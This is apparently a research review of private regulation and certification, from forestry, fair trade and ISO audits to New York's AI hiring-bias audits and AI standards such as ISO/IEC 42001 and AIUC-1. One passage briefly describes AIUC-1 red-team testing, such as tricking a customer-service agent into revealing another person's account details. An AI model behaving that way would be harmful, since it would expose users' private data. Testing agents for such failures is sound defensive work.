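An outsider can apply the triangle to any scheme by asking who put the issue on the agenda, negotiated the rules, carries them out, monitors compliance and punishes violations. When a developer writes and applies its own AI safety policy without outside review, it does nearly all of this itself.

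Governments can strengthen a private scheme without taking it over, for example by funding it or preferring certified goods in public purchasing. Grabs, Auld and Cashore (2020), in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection*, report that scholars including Abbott and Snidal have recommended that governments and international organisations steer schemes in this way, which they call "orchestration". Such support makes a scheme harder to refuse, but the scheme then depends partly on public officials who can change their minds.

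Green predicts in The Regulatory Review that private authority will be delegated when powerful states agree and a strong central institution, usually an international organisation, can supervise the private body. When states disagree and no such institution exists, entrepreneurial authority is more likely, meaning that private actors write the rules themselves.

Green's two main examples are from climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol let companies earn credits for projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. The large emitters wanted this market and agreed to have private firms check the projects, under the supervision of the UN climate secretariat. Governments disagreed much more about emissions trading in general, and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol filled the resulting gap. More than 90% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, came to report their emissions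 using private accounting standards. Green also examined a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002 and found that delegation was persistent but limited, and that states kept careful control.

Europe's AI rules resemble the delegated kind. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that companies tend to adopt the EU's harmonised standards even though they are voluntary. Governments have no comparable agreement or supervisor for AI at the global level, so Green's theory would predict more private rule-making there. But disagreement among states can't be enough to give a private standard authority, because hundreds of AI frameworks have had that opportunity and very few have gained anything like the authority of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

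Timing may also matter. Auld argued in 2014 that choices in a scheme's early years tend to persist because the groups that benefit from them gain the power to defend them. Grabs and colleagues class this as a theory of how certification bodies try to survive. The FSC's voting system is a plausible example, since a change that one chamber strongly opposes is unlikely to reach 67% of the vote. Early choices can also spread between schemes. Funders were more willing to support new schemes that followed the FSC's model, and the environmental group WWF brought that model to several of them. Britain's early quality standard similarly influenced ISO 9000.

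A design may last simply because it works, so survival alone is weak evidence for this argument. Better evidence would be a case in which most participants wanted a different design but could not get it.

### Why scholars reach different verdicts from the same cases

Scholars of private regulation often study the same few schemes and still disagree about whether those schemes work. Grabs and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to assumptions that the scholars rarely state. Scholars differ in whether they explain events by the choices of individuals and firms or by the larger structures that limit those choices, and in whether they study how a scheme operates at one time or how it changed. Grabs and colleagues use these differences to distinguish five approaches. Scholars using each approach would focus on a different aspect of the fact that few small tropical producers have FSC certificates.

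- **Calculated strategy.** A certificate costs these producers more than it earns them, so the remedy is a subsidy, a cheaper audit or more demand.
- **Learning and experiment.** The FSC noticed the problem and introduced group certificates, which suggests that the participants can improve the scheme over time.
- **Political institutions.** Producers in many countries lack secure land rights or a government that enforces forest law, and a private scheme can't easily replace either.
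- **Power in supply chains.** Large retailers set the terms and gain a safer reputation, while producers bear the cost.
- **Neo-Gramscian theory.** This approach builds on the Marxist thinker Antonio Gramsci, who studied how dominant groups keep the consent of others. Certification may protect large companies by giving their critics limited concessions.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different advice. Scholars of calculated strategy tend to be cautiously optimistic, especially when they think the problem is missing information. If buyers would pay for well-managed forests but can't recognise them, a trustworthy label is an obvious solution. Scholars who blame an imbalance of power would expect the label not to address the cause.

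Grabs and colleagues worry that officials and companies will pick the research that matches what they already believe. This could easily happen with AI. A purchasing manager who thinks buyers merely lack information about AI systems will see certification as the answer. But if the main problem is that a few developers are powerful enough to refuse outside scrutiny, a certificate they are free to decline won't solve it. The review itself is limited because Grabs and colleagues selected the literature by judgement and left out studies that measure the effects of schemes in practice.

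### Three pathways for AI standards

In 2022 Auld, Casovan and colleagues applied this research to ethical standards for AI. They described three ideal types, which they call pathways, based on what companies and campaigners want from private rules and how they expect governments to respond. Büthe and co-authors summarise the motives behind each pathway in their introduction to the journal issue containing the article.

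On the first pathway, "oppose and fend off", private rules substitute for state intervention. Companies hope to keep their freedom and avoid the reputational damage of ignoring widely accepted norms. Campaigners may choose this route too, because it lets them pressure companies directly and avoid slow official procedures that might favour business.

"Engage and push" treats private rules as material for public ones. Companies and campaigners give officials information and specific proposals, hoping governments will adopt them, because governments are better able to provide stable rules that also bind competitors. For example, a company that already tests its systems carefully has good reason to want a law that makes its rivals do the same.

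On the "lead and inspire" pathway, a private scheme tries to change what governments think they can regulate. It serves as a demonstration or blueprint for later reforms. This pathway is hard to distinguish from the second, since a detailed proposal can also give officials new ideas.

Auld and colleagues judged that the second pathway, "engage and push", prevailed. According to Büthe and co-authors, private AI rules had begun mainly as attempts to hold governments back, and the article found little sign of the third pathway in AI. The Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute is published in the Journal of European Public Policy!* gives examples of the second pathway, including the Partnership on AI's work on guidelines and the Toronto Declaration. These examples show what the issuers intended. The Toronto Declaration has little visible record of use inside companies, so a framework can be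 on the "engage and push" pathway without having any authority.

The institute's first example is its own work on AI certification with the World Economic Forum. The article discloses that two of its four authors worked at the institute, Ashley Casovan as executive director and Benjamin Faveri as a research and policy analyst. It suggests that early AI standards could gain a lasting advantage as later decisions build on them, a conclusion that favours the institute because it was developing one. But the article also predicted that private AI standards would keep multiplying, which would make it harder for any single certificate to dominate.

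They expected this because of three sources of instability, which the Responsible AI Institute explains. First, growing demand for AI rules could lead companies and campaigners to resist state measures they consider costly and ineffective. Second, "focusing events", such as a highly visible AI failure, could draw attention to private schemes and change what people want them to cover. Third, "localisation effects" arise when industries, professions and countries find that general standards don't fit their needs and write their own.

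Events since 2022 mostly fit the judgement about the second pathway. The EU's AI Act gives legal weight to standards that private bodies write. In July 2025 the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, argued in *AI governance and standards* that regulation can benefit from citing standards, which is nearly a textbook case of "engage and push". California's SB 53 is harder to classify. Developers had published safety frameworks before the state required them, which could make those frameworks a blueprint of the third kind. But the same companies may have hoped their frameworks would prevent a law or at least make it milder.

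Relying on private standards still has defenders. Mueller and Yoo defend it as a practical compromise, but a company that opposed legislation could make the same argument.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, soon after the article, was the most important event. Public debate turned towards general-purpose models and what they might become capable of. The institute's summary describes focusing events as AI failures. ChatGPT was a commercial success, but it still changed what people wanted AI rules to cover, much as the article had predicted a focusing event would.

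The institute reported that many of the organisations it worked with wanted rules specific to their industry. By the autumn of 2026 it had its own health working group and had joined another group writing a control standard for AI agents. This shows demand for specialised standards, at least among the institute's partners, but it doesn't show that organisations will follow the standards these groups write.

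The prediction that early movers gain authority has held up less well. IEEE published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016, seven years before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, yet the later standard is the better-known basis for certification. ISO's decades of relationships with auditors, purchasing departments and governments were more useful than an early start in AI. Early choices may still have mattered, but the important ones date from ISO's quality standards of the 1980s.

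The forecast is also difficult to prove wrong, because almost any mixture of pathways would fit the claim that one prevailed and the other two might grow. Because the pathways depend on motives, two researchers could assign the same standard to different pathways. A firmer test would count the private AI standards that legislators adopted over a given period and those that companies cited as a reason not to legislate.

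### The conditions and the evidence for them

The theories and the older schemes together suggest seven conditions. None is sufficient alone, and a standard can do without some of them if the first is strong enough. Chipotle's suppliers, for example, had no say in the company's rule about genetically modified ingredients.

| Condition | What an outsider can check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing costs a firm more than complying | Lost contracts, lost sales or a legal disadvantage | Strong: ISO 9000 spread along trade ties, and the FSC struggled where retailers kept uncertified suppliers |
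| Firms far from compliance can afford to join | Members' costs, and their conduct before joining | Fairly strong: small tropical producers mostly stayed out of the FSC, and the EPA's demanding programmes stayed small |
| Members that break the rules lose the benefit | Suspensions, withdrawn certificates and published findings | Mixed: a label needs this to stay credible, but 33/50 attracted members without it |
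| Buyers don't accept an easier rival | Purchasing policies that name one scheme or several | Fairly strong, but mostly from forestry |
| Firms and critics accept how the scheme makes rules | Voting rights, walkouts and public endorsements | Moderate: Swedish small owners left the FSC process, but newer schemes rely less on democratic arguments |
| A government uses or supports the standard | Laws, public contracts and funding | Strong for ISO 9000 and EU harmonised standards, though some of the authority is then the government's |
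| The scheme builds on an established position | Earlier standards, auditors and users that it inherited | Suggestive: ISO benefited from this twice, but few studies isolate the effect |

Researchers have mostly studied schemes that succeeded at least in part, which seriously biases the evidence. The FSC, fair trade and ISO 9001 have members to interview and decades of records, while a scheme that attracted nobody leaves little to study. Green observed that scholars knew a lot about a few cases but little about private authority as a whole.

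Studying only successful schemes makes some conditions look more important than they are. Suppose nine out of ten private schemes give campaigners seats on the board. Even if the seats make no difference, about nine out of ten successful schemes will have them. A researcher who looked only at the successes might conclude that the seats explain their success.

Some of the studies reduce the problem. Cashore, Auld and Newsom compared regions where the FSC won support with regions where it did not, and Coglianese and Nash included programmes that hardly anyone joined. But the FSC itself survived, and the EPA programmes that Coglianese and Nash studied weren't private. The inventories of AI ethics guidelines may offer a better sample, because they list hundreds of frameworks whether or not anyone followed them. Researchers could score each framework on the seven conditions and then check which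 ones companies used.

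## Does a certificate change conduct, or only the claim?

Certificates sometimes change conduct, but the effects vary widely, and some careful studies have found none. American chemical companies that joined a scheme that had no penalties improved more slowly than companies outside it. But American plants with ISO 14001 certificates obeyed environmental law better than comparable plants without them. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in India that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. The auditors then gave far fewer false passes, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution.

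### Separating the effect from the kind of firm that joins

The number of certificates measures uptake. A certificate's effect is the difference between what its holder does and what the holder would have done without it. Nobody can observe what the holder would have done, so researchers have to estimate it.

Suppose certified forests lose 0.5% of their trees each year and uncertified forests lose 1%. If the certified forests were already losing only 0.5% before they joined, certification did not cause the difference, and the scheme attracted owners who were already careful.

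Comparing changes is better. If the certified forests went from 0.8% to 0.5% while similar uncertified forests went from 0.8% to 0.7%, we can attribute 0.2 percentage points of the fall to certification, because the other 0.1 would probably have happened anyway. This method, known as difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Random assignment is more reliable, but few certifiers would choose their members by lottery.

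Few studies deal with this problem. De Bakker, Rasche and Ponte (2019), in *Multi-stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability*, reviewed 293 articles on schemes such as the FSC and Fairtrade. Most of the research was qualitative. Compliance figures were hard to find, and it was often unclear whether a firm had changed because it joined a scheme or for some other reason. Most conclusions about effects therefore rest on a few studies.

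### Chemical plants and environmental management

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. In the early years, the association did not require outside certification and did little to punish members that fell short.

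Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in a 2000 article, using the toxic emissions that American plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members.

This doesn't prove that Responsible Care made its members pollute more, because they may have faced problems that were harder to fix. The trade association also required its members to participate, so some companies may have accepted the codes in order to benefit from its lobbying. But the result fits the theory of clubs. All members shared the good reputation, including those that spent nothing on cleaner plants, and the association had no effective way to take it away from those companies.

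ISO 14001 requires an outside audit, and a company that fails can lose its certificate. In a 2005 study of more than 3,700 American facilities, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certification improved compliance with government environmental rules. They accounted for each facility's past record and the factors that led facilities to seek certification, so it is less likely that the result only reflects well-run facilities choosing to join.

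King and Lenox looked at toxic emissions, whereas Potoski and Prakash looked at compliance with the law, so the audits may not explain the difference between the two schemes. A plant that starts filing its reports on time and repairing its monitors promptly may comply better without polluting much less.

Olivier Boiral, however, studied nine Canadian organisations with ISO 14001 certificates and reported in 2007 that much of the activity around the standard was ceremonial. Staff maintained the paperwork auditors would want to see, but it often had little connection with their daily work, which is an example of decoupling.

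In a 2006 study of Chinese suppliers with ISO 9000 certificates, Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor found that suppliers applied the standard more seriously when customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish failure. All of the suppliers were certified, so a buyer could not tell from the certificate alone which of them had changed their conduct.

Decoupling is compatible with a positive average effect. If a third of certified plants improve a lot and the rest don't change, a study of thousands of plants will find an improvement, while a researcher who visits nine of them may find mostly empty routines. A buyer who relies on a certificate can't be sure from the average effect that its own supplier has improved.

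### Trees in Mexico and mammals in Central Africa

Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter tested in 2018 whether FSC certification slowed deforestation in Mexico. They had records of when forest management units were certified and how much tree cover each unit lost. They matched certified units with similar uncertified ones and compared how deforestation changed in each group. They could not rule out that certification had no effect.

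Joeri Zwerts and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in 2024. They placed automatic cameras in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them FSC-certified, and collected about 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species. The cameras recorded mammals more often in the certified concessions. The difference was largest for animals over 10 kilograms and for species that most need protection, such as forest elephants and gorillas. Rodents and other small species made up a larger share of the animals in the uncertified concessions.

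Both findings can be right because the studies measured different kinds of damage. A satellite can show that the trees are still standing but not whether hunters have killed the elephants beneath them. Loggers in Central Africa usually remove a few valuable trees per hectare and leave most of the canopy, so even a badly run concession may show little deforestation. The logging roads are a greater danger to wildlife because they let hunters reach remote forest. Certified companies are expected to close old roads, control access and stop vehicles from carrying illegally hunted meat, all of which they can do on their own land.

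In Mexico, most of the certified forests belong to communities that already need government permits to log. Communities organised enough to seek a certificate may have had little deforestation left to prevent. Timber rules also do little to stop people clearing forest for farming. Certification could still have improved things the Mexican study did not measure, such as safety at work or protection of streams.

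The studies also differ in strength. Blackman and colleagues followed forests over time, so they could account for lasting differences between certified and uncertified ones. Zwerts and colleagues compared concessions that were already certified with others that were not, and the certified companies might have had more wildlife, or better managers, from the start. The Mexican study could still have missed a small effect.

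### Who gained from fair trade in Costa Rica

The fair trade cooperatives described earlier gained little on average after paying for certification. Raluca Dragusanu, Eduardo Montero and Nathan Nunn studied how such gains were divided. Their 2022 article covers all of Costa Rica's coffee mills from 1999 to 2014 and uses data on household incomes.

Certified mills received higher prices and earned more revenue. The advantage was greatest when the world price was low and the guaranteed minimum applied. Farm owners in areas with more certification had higher incomes. But the intermediaries who handle coffee between farm and export earned less, and hired coffee workers, who are generally poorer than the owners, had no clear gain.

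Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the middlemen. That may be what many shoppers want, since fair trade groups have long promised to give farmers a larger share of the price. A shopper who expects the label to help the poorest people on a coffee farm would be disappointed. The study found a real effect, but shoppers can easily infer a broader one from the claim on the packet.

Certification was not random here either. Mills that join may be better run or quicker to find foreign buyers, although following the same mills over time controls for constant differences between them.

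### Factories that passed

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of the people inside. About three weeks before the fire, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety.

A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. Auditors could not be expected to predict arson, but they could have checked whether workers could get out of the building. The certificate was recent, so the usual excuse that conditions had deteriorated since the audit is hard to accept. The case shows that a factory could pass an audit under a demanding standard while lacking one of the most basic protections, although a single case can't show how often certified factories are dangerous.

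Other auditors have changed some conditions and missed others. Bartley describes Yue Yuen's operations in China. The company is the world's largest maker of athletic shoes and supplied Nike, Adidas and Reebok. When those brands and the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group, began sending auditors, managers falsified records and coached workers on what to say. As the scrutiny continued, the managers made some real changes, including replacing toxic glues with safer ones.

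In 2014, however, workers discovered that the company had not been making the social insurance payments that Chinese law required. More than 40,000 of them went on strike for ten days. The company had won praise for going beyond its legal duties while failing to meet a basic one. Safer glue is relatively cheap and easy to show to an auditor. Correcting the insurance payments for tens of thousands of people would have cost much more.

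Bartley concludes that private rules on land and labour in China and Indonesia have mostly failed to produce meaningful sustainability or fairness, though they were not purely ceremonial. He partly blames superficial audits, but he puts more blame on the hope that a global standard can insulate a factory from local politics. The local government, the police and the official trade union are always present, while an auditor may visit for a few days a year.

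### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

An auditor whose client can hire someone else next year has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send the results to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

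Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half in a reformed system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

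- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the policy but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

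Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

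"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly about the plants in the reformed one. Because the same firms behaved differently under different incentives, better firms volunteering for the reform can't explain the improvement.

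About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the other group and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

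The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The penalties help explain why. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when it found a plant slightly over a limit, but in over 70% when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit, and the reductions were concentrated among them. Plants just over the limit had much less reason to spend money on reducing pollution.

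The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They argue that the reforms depend on one another. With a higher fee but no repeat checks, for example, an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

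Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors.

The law required Gujarat's audits, and the regulator could close a plant. A private certifier can usually only withdraw a certificate, so the same reforms might make its reports more honest but change conduct less than they did in Gujarat. The conflict of interest is just as common in private schemes. In every audit market the researchers knew of, the audited organisation hired its own auditor.

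### New York's bias audits

The best-documented attempt to require outside audits of AI is New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. It covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group. If a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio far below 0.8.

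According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law's rules also don't specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from other companies, so an auditor hired by the employer may not be able to examine the underlying system directly.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

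The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law applies only if the tool's output carries enough weight in the decision, so two companies can use identical software and have different duties. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not. *Null Compliance* is named after the resulting problem that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

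Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, failed this test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The two findings are not directly comparable, because a tool fails if any one of its ratios is too low. Still, they suggest that employers were more willing to publish favourable audits.

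For an employer with a bad audit result, breaking the disclosure law could be cheaper than publishing the audit. The law's penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published audit showing a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. It concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, as of early November 2024. It found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list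 of the largest American companies.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

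Relying on complaints was unlikely to work even with a better hotline, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them and can't see how much weight the employer gave the score.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the agency had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decision-making was among the agency's priorities, and the law firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The early results show how the law worked when employers had little reason to fear enforcement, and that may change.

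The law did change some conduct. According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some employers avoided the tools even without enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This helped applicants if the human recruiters were less biased than the software, but employers don't have to audit recruiters for bias. Researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination because so few results are public.

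### Which design features go with real effects

Most of the successful cases include penalties, but penalties depend on reliable information. Gujarat's regulator could already close plants under the old system, but false reports hid many of the violations it might have punished. Even with honest reports, plants just over the limit faced mild penalties and barely changed. New York also had fines, but it rarely learned who owed them.

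Strong evidence supports paying auditors independently as part of the Gujarat package. No study described here tests independent payment alone, and it probably wouldn't work alone, because a guaranteed fee doesn't ensure that an auditor does the work. ISO 14001 seems to have improved legal compliance even though companies pay their own certifiers. Certificates can therefore have value despite this conflict of interest, but the conflict leaves buyers unable to tell good certificates from bad ones.

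Repeat checks can cost less than expected. The Gujarat engineers needed to repeat only a fifth of the readings, though they did need something they could measure again. Two people can sample the same pipe and compare the numbers, whereas another auditor's opinion that managers take safety seriously is harder to check.

Measuring outcomes also lets outsiders see whether a scheme works. Researchers could judge Responsible Care because American law already required plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the scheme. New York's law also requires figures, but only from employers that decide it applies to them, so there is no comparable record for the rest. Measurement has a drawback too, since firms tend to improve whatever the auditor counts. The city's audits don't test for age or disability, so a hiring tool can have good ratios for sex and race and still treat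 older or disabled applicants unfairly.

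## How have AI standards and certificates fared?

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, appears to have spread further than any other voluntary AI certificate. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic are certified, and much smaller software companies advertise their certificates to corporate buyers. But auditors examine how a company manages its AI, so a certificate is weak evidence that any particular model is safe. Schemes that examine individual products have fewer known holders. The EU's harmonised standards are backed by law, but by late 2026 only one was ready to use.

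### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to control its AI. At a company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, the standard requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and make clear who is responsible for what. Staff must assess the software's risks and its likely effects on applicants, decide how to reduce those risks, check whether the measures work and fix any that don't.

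DQS's *ISO 42001 explained* describes ten clauses that follow the pattern of ISO's other management standards, plus an annex of 38 controls specific to AI. The controls cover matters such as the quality of training data, information for users and the duties of suppliers. A company adopting the standard chooses the controls it needs and must justify leaving any out.

The auditor first reads the company's documents, then visits to see whether staff follow them, according to KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025). The Swiss certifier SQS issues certificates for three years and returns every year for a shorter surveillance audit.

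For the hiring software, an auditor might ask for the latest bias test, the name of the person who reviewed it and a record of what happened next. Like ISO 9001, the standard doesn't require any particular level of performance, so two vendors can hold the same certificate even if one's software rejects far more qualified women than the other's.

The certificate is even weaker evidence about the most advanced models. The standard has no list of dangerous capabilities to test for, and a certificate can cover less than a buyer assumes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which lets customers use models that other companies trained. The certificate is evidence of how Amazon runs the service, but not of how those companies built their models.

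Certifiers of AI management systems have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, only since July 2025. It adds to the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). It covers what auditors must know about AI, how certifiers calculate the length of an audit and what a certificate must state. Accreditors can use it to decide which certifiers to approve.

The rules on audit length may matter most, because a minimum number of days makes it harder for certifiers to win clients with quick, cheap audits like those in Gujarat. But clients still choose and pay their certifier, so the main conflict of interest remains. AWS and other early holders also got their certificates before the new rulebook existed.

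### Who holds the certificate, and why

The AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, still has few certificates compared with ISO's established standards. Global ACI first included it in its annual survey in the edition covering the end of 2025. Across all the standards in that survey, Global ACI counted more than 3.28 million certificates, about 2.95 million of them for quality, environmental management and safety at work. The remaining tenth covers ISO/IEC 42001 and every other standard in the survey, including the information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which Global STD put at 96,709 certificates in 2024.

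Holders' own figures are less reliable. In *Among the Giants* (2026), the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group counted itself among fewer than 400 holders worldwide. It gave no source, and a newly certified company benefits from making its certificate sound rare.

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work on competing documents. The interviewees reported low uptake of international AI standards, with the exception of ISO/IEC 42001, which companies were beginning to use. One explanation was that developers can choose similar guidance from government AI safety institutes and industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum instead. Many of the interviewees had an interest in standards succeeding, which makes their reports of low uptake more believable.

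The best-known holders are large technology companies. AI CERTs, a training provider, names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic. Their reasons, and those of smaller holders, mostly concern customers:

- AWS says the certificate gives customers further assurance about its commitment to responsible AI.
- Aventra Group says it lets corporate clients "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that take months.
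- KPMG Canada (2026) says boards and regulators increasingly ask how companies govern AI, and that getting certified gave it experience to share with clients.
- The Saudi standards organisation SASO, which uses AI in its laboratories, told its certifier BSI that the certificate reflects its commitment to responsible AI.

These are publicity statements, so they are better evidence of what certificate holders hope buyers will think than of what buyers have demanded. KPMG also sells help with certification. A contract requiring the certificate would be much stronger evidence of authority, but such contracts are usually private.

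Roberts and Ziosi give a reason to expect buyers to put less pressure on AI model developers than car makers put on their suppliers. Companies in every industry use the same general-purpose models, so no single buyer has the power over a developer that Walmart or Ford had over its suppliers. A small vendor such as Airship could lose a sale without a certificate, but Anthropic could probably refuse to get one and keep most of its customers.

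An audit costs more for a larger organisation or a longer list of AI systems, because it takes more auditor-days. Staff time spent writing and following the procedures can easily cost more than the audit. A company that already has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can reuse some of its existing procedures, since the two standards share a structure. This favours established software vendors over a start-up with ten employees.

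### Certificates for individual products

IEEE took a different approach with its 7000 series, which deals with how engineers design a system. IEEE 7000 itself sets out a process in which engineers ask the people a system will affect what they value, then turn the answers into technical requirements. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups, so a designer can specify how much a user or an accident investigator should be able to learn about the system. IEEE 7003, from 2024, gives methods for finding and reducing bias. Roberts and Ziosi note that IEEE is also working on criteria for evaluating large language models.

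CertifAIEd, IEEE's certification scheme, has its own criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. An assessor first works out which criteria matter for the product. Privacy, for example, may be critical for a system that reads patients' letters but almost irrelevant for one that sorts photographs of machine parts. The developer then supplies evidence that the product meets the relevant criteria. The City of Vienna was an early holder of the certificate.

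A CertifAIEd assessment examines the product much more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, but it is harder to reuse. A buyer with 50 software suppliers can ask all of them for ISO/IEC 42001. To use CertifAIEd the same way, the buyer would need to know which product each supplier had certified, which criteria the assessor had applied and whether the supplier had changed the product since. IEEE has the expertise and reputation to run such a scheme, but a purchasing department that wants one standard question for every supplier will find ISO/IEC 42001 simpler to use.

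The Responsible AI Institute also set out to certify individual systems, for uses such as lending and hiring. Its programme began before ISO published its AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and it had member companies, but it had no network of certifiers and corporate buyers like ISO's. In their 2026 announcements, vendors tend to cite the ISO standard, and some cite a newer certificate, AIUC-1.

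### AIUC-1 and quarterly testing

The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or updating records. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose writer belongs to the consortium behind the standard, describes more than 50 safeguards in six areas. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with guests from AIUC and its first auditor, lists these areas as data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

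The main difference from ISO/IEC 42001 is that testers try to make the product fail. They run thousands of simulated attacks, which might include trying to trick a customer-service agent into revealing someone else's account details. The vendor receives a long report and a certificate. The certificate lasts a year, but outside testers repeat the tests every quarter, and AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. An agent can behave differently when its underlying model changes, so annual testing could miss months of new behaviour.

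The demand comes mainly from corporate security departments. The audit firm Schellman reports that the consortium includes more than 60 security chiefs and other security leaders from large American companies. Its members include JPMorgan, which buys a great deal of software, and Salesforce, which sells it. A security chief who helped write the standard may well ask vendors about it, but membership doesn't oblige anyone to ask.

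Fieldguide (2026), whose agents do work for accounting firms, is one of the holders. An anonymous online guide, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, also lists the automation company UiPath, the customer-service company Intercom and the voice company ElevenLabs, which also contributed to the standard. This is not a full list. Buyers can check some certificates in the STAR registry, a public list of security assessments kept by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

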